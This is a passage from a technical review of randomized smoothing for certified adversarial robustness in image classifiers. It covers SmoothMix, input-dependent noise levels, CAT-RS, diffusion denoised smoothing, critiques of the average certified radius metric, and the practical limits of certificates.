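Jeong and colleagues varied the settings on MNIST at σ = 1.0, without the one-step adversary. One experiment imposed a hard limit on the attack distance:

| Limit on attack distance | ACR |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.723 |
| 4 | 1.751 |
| 6 | 1.778 |
| 8 | 1.788 |
| None | 1.789 |

Gaussian training scored 1.620, so even the tightest limit preserved most of the improvement. The increase from 1.723 to 1.788 supports using distant adversarial examples. Eight steps of length 1 cannot move an example farther than 8, so the last two rows describe essentially the same attack and do not show that an unlimited search helps.

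The attack did not have to be precise. A single step of length 8 worked nearly as well as eight steps of length 1. Using one noisy copy instead of four lowered the ACR from 1.789 to 1.744 and clean accuracy from 95.5% to 94.5%, while eight copies brought no further gain in ACR. Raising η from 4 to 16 lowered the ACR only from 1.820 to 1.812, and clean accuracy from 94.0% to 92.9%. Over this range, SmoothMix did not collapse as consistency regularization did at large weights.

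Jeong and colleagues examined the proposed mechanism in a separate experiment on CIFAR-10. They compared a network trained with Gaussian noise to one trained with SmoothMix, finding an adversarial example for each test image and measuring where the predicted label changed on the line between the two. They report that SmoothMix improved the balance of confidence between the two ends, but they measured only where the label changed, not the confidence beyond that point. Repeating the vote measurements from distances 0 to 5 on a network trained with SmoothMix would have tested the hypothesis more directly.

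### Noise levels that vary from image to image

SmoothMix training is meant to give each image a suitable radius while σ stays the same for every image. One could instead choose σ separately for each test image, with little noise near a class boundary and more noise far from one. Motasem Alfarra and three co-authors proposed such a method in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2020). In an appendix to the SmoothMix paper, Jeong and colleagues prove a theorem against the general idea of choosing σ per image.

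The usual certificate compares an image with its neighbors under the same noise. If the classifier switches to a different σ at a neighboring point, the votes at the image may barely constrain the votes there. Suppose that a share p of the image's noisy copies receive the top label at noise level σ, and that a nearby point uses another level τ. By the theorem, some base classifier with exactly this p gives the label a share of at most C/d at the nearby point, where d is the number of pixel values and C is a constant that does not depend on d. The guaranteed share therefore approaches zero as d grows, however close the two points are.

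The reason is that in high dimensions, the length of Gaussian noise is almost always close to σ√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the noise has a length near 27.7 at σ = 0.5 and near 30.5 at σ = 0.55. Both lengths typically vary by only about 0.4, so the two sets of noisy copies lie on thin, separate shells around the image. A base classifier could classify the copies on the inner shell as "cat" and those on the outer shell as "dog". The smoothed label would then flip when σ rose from 0.5 to 0.55, even with the image unchanged.

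This is a worst case, and a trained network may not behave that way. The theorem also gives no practical limit on how much σ can vary, because C grows without bound as the two noise levels approach each other. For σ = 0.5 and 0.55 on CIFAR-10, with p = 0.9, C/d is still above one half, which is too weak to rule out a certificate.

At about the same time, Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, derived usable limits on how much the noise level can vary between inputs. They extended the Neyman–Pearson argument to unequal noise levels and found that the worst-case classifier then has a spherical boundary instead of a flat one. On CIFAR-10 with p = 0.9, no certificate of this kind is possible if a neighboring point's σ is less than 97.3% of the image's. Even at p = 0.99993, about the highest value that CERTIFY can establish,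 the limit is 94.5%. On ImageNet, the limits are 99.7% and 99.3%. These are minimum requirements for points right next to the image, and certifying a useful radius requires even closer noise levels.

Súkeník and colleagues then built a valid method within these limits. It raises σ for images far from their 20 nearest training images, but σ changes by only about 1% or 2% per unit of distance. Certified accuracy was higher than with constant noise at base noise levels of 0.12 and 0.25 but generally lower at 0.5, and the differences in clean accuracy were not statistically significant. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) likewise found no notable improvement from this design. It also describes an opposing argument by Anderson and Sojoudi that smoothing must depend on the input to suit the data distribution.

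The same analysis showed that several earlier methods had no valid guarantee because they chose the best σ for each test image and then applied the ordinary certificate. *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* acknowledges the problem and adds a memory of earlier inputs and their certified regions, which prevents regions with different labels from overlapping. The guarantee is sound, but the classifier has to store past inputs, and its answers can depend on the order of those inputs. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) calls such losses in performance the "price paid for soundness".

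*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that adapts without a memory. The classifier adds noise to the image and uses the result to compute a mask that keeps the relevant parts. It then adds fresh noise to the masked image and predicts a label. The second noise level depends on the mask, but for any given mask it is the same for the original image and its perturbed copy, which avoids the problem of separate shells. The certificate uses results from differential privacy to account for the information that both steps reveal. If the steps have noise levels σ₁ and σ₂, the total noise level σ in the certificate satisfies 1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂². For example, a total of 0.5 allows 1.0 in the first step and 0.58 in the second.

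Lyu and colleagues improved accuracy by up to 15 percentage points on a benchmark adapted from CIFAR-10, and certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 1.6 points. But their method defends against attacks that can change each pixel value by only a limited amount. Masking allows less noise under that limit because it removes pixels the attacker could have changed. Under an ℓ2 limit, the attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation on the remaining pixels, so the benefit disappears. Their method therefore does not replace SmoothMix, which addresses ℓ2 attacks.

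Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) proved in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that, for ℓ2 attacks, the noise level σ may differ between images as long as it stays constant within each certified region. One smoothed classifier selects σ from 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 and certifies that small perturbations cannot change its choice. A second classifier labels the image using that σ. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. Sun and colleagues train the selector with consistency regularization, chosen for its speed.

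They credit the added freedom to a proof that avoids the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The earlier theorems do not rule out this design, though, because they concern noise levels that differ within the region to be certified. Súkeník and colleagues show that the worst-case boundary becomes flat again wherever σ is equal, and Jeong and colleagues conclude only that σ must be almost constant inside the region. In their main text, Jeong and colleagues go further and present the theorem as a reason to prefer better training over noise that varies by image.

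On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues' adaptive classifier certified 45.3% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 39.2% for a cascade of noise levels that Jeong and Shin had proposed in 2024. Certification took about 60% longer than with a single noise level. A classifier with σ fixed at 0.5, without the extra fine-tuning that Sun and colleagues gave theirs, did better at moderate radii. It certified 49.5% at radius 0.5 and was still ahead at 1.25, but it certified nothing at 1.75, where the adaptive classifier reached 8.8% and one with σ fixed at 1.0 reached 7.3%.

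## 2022 to 2026: Later methods, a disputed metric and the limits of the certificate

Choosing the noise level separately for each image had proved hard to certify. The KAIST group next adapted the training to each image instead, requiring less robustness for images that are hard for the network to classify and more for easy ones.

### Confidence-aware training

A network will never correctly label nearly all the noisy copies of some images, and training it to do so can lower its accuracy on other images. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (Jeong, Kim and Shin, 2022) introduced CAT-RS, a training method designed around this trade-off. It makes four noisy copies of each training image and uses the share that the network labels correctly to estimate the image's robustness with little computation.

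The first part of the loss draws a number K from a binomial distribution with four trials, using the share of the four copies that the network labels correctly as the success probability. It then trains the network on only the K copies with the lowest loss, or on one copy if K is 0. If the network labels three of the four correctly, K averages 3 and equals 4 in about a third of the draws, so the copy with the highest loss is left out about two-thirds of the time.

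The second part applies only when K equals 4. Random noise seldom produces a mistake on an image that the network already handles well, so CAT-RS searches for one. It shifts each noise sample a short distance to where the network's prediction differs most from a target prediction, and trains on the worst of the four. It again measures this difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, an idea taken from consistency regularization. The target comes from a network already trained with Gaussian noise. Unlike SmoothAdv and SmoothMix, which move the image, CAT-RS moves the noise.

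On CIFAR-10, CAT-RS reached ACRs of 0.562, 0.757 and 0.815 at the three noise levels. These are 0.009, 0.020 and 0.042 above SmoothMix's best scores, and 0.010, 0.037 and 0.059 above those of consistency regularization alone. At σ = 0.5, CAT-RS had higher certified accuracy than SmoothMix at every reported radius. Compared with consistency regularization, its clean accuracy was two percentage points lower, but its certified accuracy at radius 1.75 was 4.5 points higher. The claim to a record is weaker at σ = 1.0, where Jeong and colleagues call SmoothMix the previous best although their own table lists SmoothAdv higher, at 0.790. SmoothAdv combined with consistency regularization had also reached 0.816 in 2020.

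The ImageNet result at σ = 1.0 is more convincing. CAT-RS had an ACR of 1.071, against 1.047 for SmoothMix and 0.982 for consistency regularization. It also matched the 44% clean accuracy of Gaussian training, while the other two fell to 40% and 41%. On CIFAR-10 images with common corruptions such as fog and snow, CAT-RS averaged 70.1% accuracy, against 67.7% for SmoothMix and 65.6% for consistency regularization. Training it takes about as much computation as SmoothAdv or SmoothMix, so it lacks the low compute requirement that was the main attraction of the 2020 method.

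### Removing the noise first

All these methods teach the base classifier to recognize noisy images. Denoised smoothing instead puts a second model, the denoiser, in front of an ordinary classifier to remove the noise. The certificate still holds because the theorem sets no conditions on the base classifier f, so the denoiser and the ordinary classifier together can serve as f. Hadi Salman and four co-authors introduced the idea in 2020 with denoisers they had trained themselves. They certified 33% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, compared with the 49% that Gaussian training had achieved.

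Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a publicly available diffusion model as the denoiser. A diffusion model generates images by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. During its training, it sees images multiplied by √α with Gaussian noise of variance 1 − α added, for many values of α. The method handles each noisy copy as follows:

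1. Find the step in the model's schedule where (1 − α)/α equals σ², so that the proportion of noise to image is the same.
2. Multiply the noisy copy by √α.
3. Run the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image.
4. Label the estimate with the ordinary classifier.

CERTIFY then counts the labels as usual. Classifiers were more accurate on the blurry image from a single run of the model than on the sharper image from the full step-by-step process. The standard version of that process adds fresh noise at every step and tends to add details that weren't in the original, sometimes turning the image into a different object. Training on many noise levels also helps. At σ = 0.5, a classifier reached 72.3% accuracy on images cleaned by a standard diffusion model, compared with 60.1% on images cleaned by a denoiser trained solely at σ = 0.5.

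The table gives each method's best certified accuracy over the three noise levels, from the comparison by Carlini and colleagues.

| Dataset | Radius | Consistency regularization | SmoothMix | Diffusion denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 68.8% | 67.9% | 76.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 58.1% | 57.9% | 63.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 48.5% | 47.7% | 45.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 37.8% | 37.2% | 32.1% |
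| ImageNet | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 44% | 43% | 54.3% |
| ImageNet | 1.5 | 34% | 38% | 38.1% |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 24% | 26% | 29.5% |
| ImageNet | 3.0 | 17% | 20% | 13.1% |

The CIFAR-10 figures for consistency regularization at radii 0.75 and 1.0 come from combining it with SmoothAdv. Consistency regularization alone reached 46.7% and 36.2%.

Diffusion denoising is far ahead of the specially trained networks at small radii but behind them at large ones. Carlini and colleagues suspect that under heavy noise the diffusion model sometimes fills in features of the wrong class. They also say that their method outperforms the specially trained networks on ImageNet up to radius 2, but their table lists an ensemble method with 39.8% at radius 1.5 and 30.4% at 2.0, slightly above their results.

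The comparison is uneven because the CIFAR-10 system uses a classifier with 87 million parameters, pretrained on a much larger image collection. With a smaller classifier trained only on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 55.7%, below both KAIST methods. Fine-tuning that classifier on denoised images raised certified accuracy to 63.8% at radius 0.5 and 49.5% at radius 0.75. Beating the earlier methods at these radii therefore requires some additional training but not extra data. Certification is also slow. The system processes 825 CIFAR-10 images a second on a data-center graphics card, so 100,000 noisy copies of one image take about two minutes.

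The two approaches can be combined. *DiffSmooth* (2023) describes a method that cleans images with a diffusion model and then applies a second, local smoothing step to improve classifiers already trained for robustness. It reports higher certified robustness than eight other methods.

### A cascade of noise levels

Jeong and Shin adopted diffusion denoising in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023). One diffusion model can handle any noise level, so they combine several smoothed classifiers, each with a different σ, in a cascade. The cascade starts with the highest σ and accepts a label if more than half the noisy copies agree on it. Otherwise it tries the next lower σ, and it abstains if no level produces a majority. Each classifier keeps the same σ for all inputs, which avoids the problem that undermined earlier attempts to vary the noise.

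The certificate has to cover every noise level the cascade passed through. Suppose that at σ = 1.0 "cat" receives 45% of the votes and "dog" 30%, and that at σ = 0.5 "cat" receives 90%. The classifier at σ = 0.5 alone would give a radius of 0.64. But a perturbation could push "dog" above one half at σ = 1.0, and the cascade would then stop there with the wrong label. That requires a perturbation of at least 1.0 × Φ⁻¹(0.7) = 0.52, so the certified radius is 0.52.

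If a high-noise classifier is confidently wrong, the cascade stops before reaching a better one. To counter this, Jeong and Shin fine-tune the diffusion model. When two noisy copies of a training image receive the same wrong label, an "anti-consistency" loss pushes their predictions apart. This loss targets the same overconfidence as SmoothMix and reverses the 2020 penalty, which encourages agreement whether the label is right or wrong. A second loss raises the probability of the correct label on the other copies.

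Compared with plain diffusion denoising on CIFAR-10, with noise levels up to 1.0, the cascade and the fine-tuning together raised clean accuracy from 48.6% to 79.6% and certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 21.9% to 25.0%. Consistency regularization, applied to the same large classifier without a denoiser, reached 43.1% and 22.3%. Jeong and Shin chose baselines that take little compute to train and did not include SmoothMix.

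The smaller networks from 2020 and 2021 did better at large radii. At σ = 1.0, consistency regularization had certified 30.0% of images at radius 1.0 and SmoothMix 30.2%, and both had higher ACRs than the cascade's 0.645. The cascade's ACR is slightly lower than it could have been because Jeong and Shin certified with 10,000 noisy copies, which reduces the maximum radius from 3.81σ to about 3.2σ. On ImageNet, the cascade with fine-tuning also certified fewer images at radius 2.0, with 14.1% compared with 24% and 26% for the two earlier methods at σ = 1.0, although its clean accuracy was 72.5% and theirs was about 40%.

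*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses the mismatch between denoised images and the clean ones that classifiers learn from. Its method trains on the cases where this mismatch does the most harm, and the paper reports the best certified accuracy and ACR so far for diffusion denoised smoothing.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much higher percentages on CIFAR-10, from 84.3% at radius 0.5 to 76.1% at radius 3.0, but its radii limit a different measure of the attack, the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes in all pixel values. An ℓ1 radius of 3.0 on a CIFAR-10 image guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 3.0/√3,072, or about 0.05. The method also calculates the effect of noise on a locally linear approximation of the network, while Cohen and colleagues' certificate needs no such linear approximation.

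### What the average certified radius rewards

Much of the evidence for consistency regularization and SmoothMix consists of ACR scores. Sun and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using the metric. They surveyed 13 papers on smoothing from leading conferences and found ten that customized the model and claimed state-of-the-art results. Seven of these, including the papers on consistency regularization, SmoothMix and CAT-RS, relied on ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

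A classifier that labels every image "cat" shows how ACR can mislead. On CIFAR-10 it correctly classifies the 10% of test images that show cats. All its votes agree, so each of those images gets the maximum radius of 3.81σ. The ACR is therefore 0.1 × 3.81σ, or about 0.95 at σ = 2.5, which is higher than the 0.816 that Jeong and Shin reported as their best result in 2020.

However, published comparisons hold σ fixed, and at σ = 1.0 the same classifier scores only 0.38, less than Gaussian training. In Sun and colleagues' theorem, the score rises with the number of noisy copies instead of the amount of noise, but only very slowly. At σ = 1.0, the classifier would need roughly 4 × 10¹⁶ copies per image to pass 0.816. The example proves that a high ACR doesn't guarantee a useful classifier, but not that the published rankings are wrong.

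The number of noisy copies can change a ranking in less extreme cases. Sun and colleagues compare two classifiers on a balanced two-class dataset at σ = 1.0. One gives every image the same label, so it mislabels half of them. The other labels every image correctly on 90% of its noisy copies. The constant classifier has the higher ACR with 50 copies (0.565 against 0.544), the lower ACR with 100 (0.750 against 0.756), and the higher ACR again with 200 (0.913 against 0.909) and with any larger number.

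The other argument against average certified radius (ACR) applies directly to the published results: a training method can raise ACR by doing better on easy images while neglecting hard ones. Raising the share of an image's noisy copies that are labeled correctly from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7σ to its radius, as much as raising the share from zero to 0.76. An image adds nothing to ACR if its share is below one half.

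To test whether existing methods do this, Sun and colleagues measured how strongly each image affects the network's weights. At σ = 0.5, easy images had 0.45 times the influence of hard ones in a network with Gaussian training. The ratio was 0.78 with consistency regularization, 0.99 with SmoothMix and 4.28 with CAT-RS. These three methods also left more images with almost no correct votes than Gaussian training did.

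They then designed a method to exploit the metric. It discards training images that are still hard for the network after a warm-up period, trains on the easiest remaining ones more often, and searches for noise that causes mistakes on them. The method set a new ACR record on CIFAR-10, with 0.844 at σ = 1.0. On ImageNet, it achieved 85% to 97% of the best earlier improvement over Gaussian training. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.5.

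| Method | ACR | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training, four noisy copies | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| Consistency regularization | 0.716 | 64.1% | 57.6% | 50.3% | 35.9% | 22.6% |
| SmoothMix | 0.738 | 60.6% | 55.2% | 49.3% | 37.6% | 26.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
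| Sun and colleagues' method | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

The certified accuracies confirm that consistency regularization and SmoothMix made real progress. At radius 1.0, they certify 12 and 14 percentage points more images, respectively, than Gaussian training, and that advantage remains whichever metric is used. Sun and colleagues agree that the field has advanced at large radii.

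Consistency regularization lowers clean accuracy by more than the 2020 results suggested. Its clean accuracy is 4.6 to 5.8 points below that of Gaussian training with four noisy copies per image, whereas the loss was at most 1.4 points when Gaussian training used one copy. Neither comparison is quite even, because consistency regularization uses two copies.

Neglecting hard images does not always reduce accuracy, though. When Sun and colleagues discarded the hard images and changed nothing else, clean accuracy at σ = 0.5 was 68.4%, almost the same as with Gaussian training, and certified accuracy was higher at every other reported radius. The network was mostly getting the discarded images wrong anyway.

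The constant classifier, which ignores its input, is also a useful baseline for reading such tables. On CIFAR-10 it certifies 10% of images at every radius up to 3.81σ. At σ = 1.0 and radius 2.5, consistency regularization certifies 11.6% and SmoothMix 13.6%, which is barely better. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the baseline is only about 0.1%, so certifying 17% or 20% at radius 3.0 is a substantial achievement.

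Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the full distribution of the vote share, or the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels, as Carlini and colleagues do. Jeong and Shin had already objected to the second option in their 2023 paper, because a curve assembled from several noise levels doesn't describe any single classifier. Someone using it would have to know which σ suits each image. The objection doesn't apply if the user fixes one radius in advance and picks the best classifier for it, which is the situation Sun and colleagues have in mind.

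### What a certificate leaves open

In the broader-impact statement of their 2020 paper, Jeong and Shin call adversarial robustness one of the most important research problems for AI safety, with applications in medical diagnosis, speech recognition and autonomous driving. They hope their method's simplicity will encourage people to use smoothing in real systems, but they note that smoothing needs a very large number of network evaluations for one reliable answer and that a gap remains between its theoretical guarantee and robustness in practice. They warn that practitioners could easily misuse it and gain a "false sense of security".

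In their 2023 paper, Jeong and Shin describe robustness as "a bare minimum requirement" for reliable deep learning and say that safety research also needs other work, such as monitoring and alignment. They still list the computation needed for each prediction as the main practical drawback, and the cascade can increase it. Using 100 noisy copies instead of thousands would reduce the computation, but the classifier would abstain more often.

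In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) develop the worry about false security, arguing that certified robustness does not yet make models secure. A certificate does not establish that the label is right, or that nobody has already tampered with the image. If an attacker has altered an image enough for the classifier to mislabel it confidently, CERTIFY will return a radius for the wrong label. Researchers avoid this problem on test sets by counting mislabeled images as failures, but someone running the classifier on new images does not know the true labels.

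The certificate does give useful information if the attacker's strength has a known limit. Suppose no attacker can move an image by more than 0.5, and a received image has a certified radius of 0.6. The original image is inside the certified region, so the attack has not changed the label. Cullen and colleagues accept this reasoning but point out that the shared label may still be wrong. Real attackers may also exceed the limit.

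Attackers also don't have to measure their changes by the ℓ2 norm. If an attacker alters every pixel value slightly, an ℓ2 radius r covers changes of only r/√d per value, where d is the number of pixel values. For r = 0.5, that is about 2.3 of the 255 brightness levels on CIFAR-10. On a 224 by 224 ImageNet image, it is a third of one level, which is smaller than any change an ordinary image file can store. Rotating or shifting an image usually falls outside the guarantee.

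Cullen and colleagues go further and argue that certificates can help attackers. An attacker who knows the published radius can skip the region inside it when searching for adversarial examples, so they recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. They also fear that system owners who trust a guarantee will neglect other defenses, a result they call "security theater".

They consider two replies. One is that an incomplete defense is still better than none. They agree, but think the word "guarantee" will lead people to expect more protection than they get. The other is that certificates are still a research tool for specialists, who understand the limits. They answer that specialists' claims eventually reach people who don't. Both answers are about how researchers describe certificates and how others use them, and neither disputes the mathematics of smoothing.
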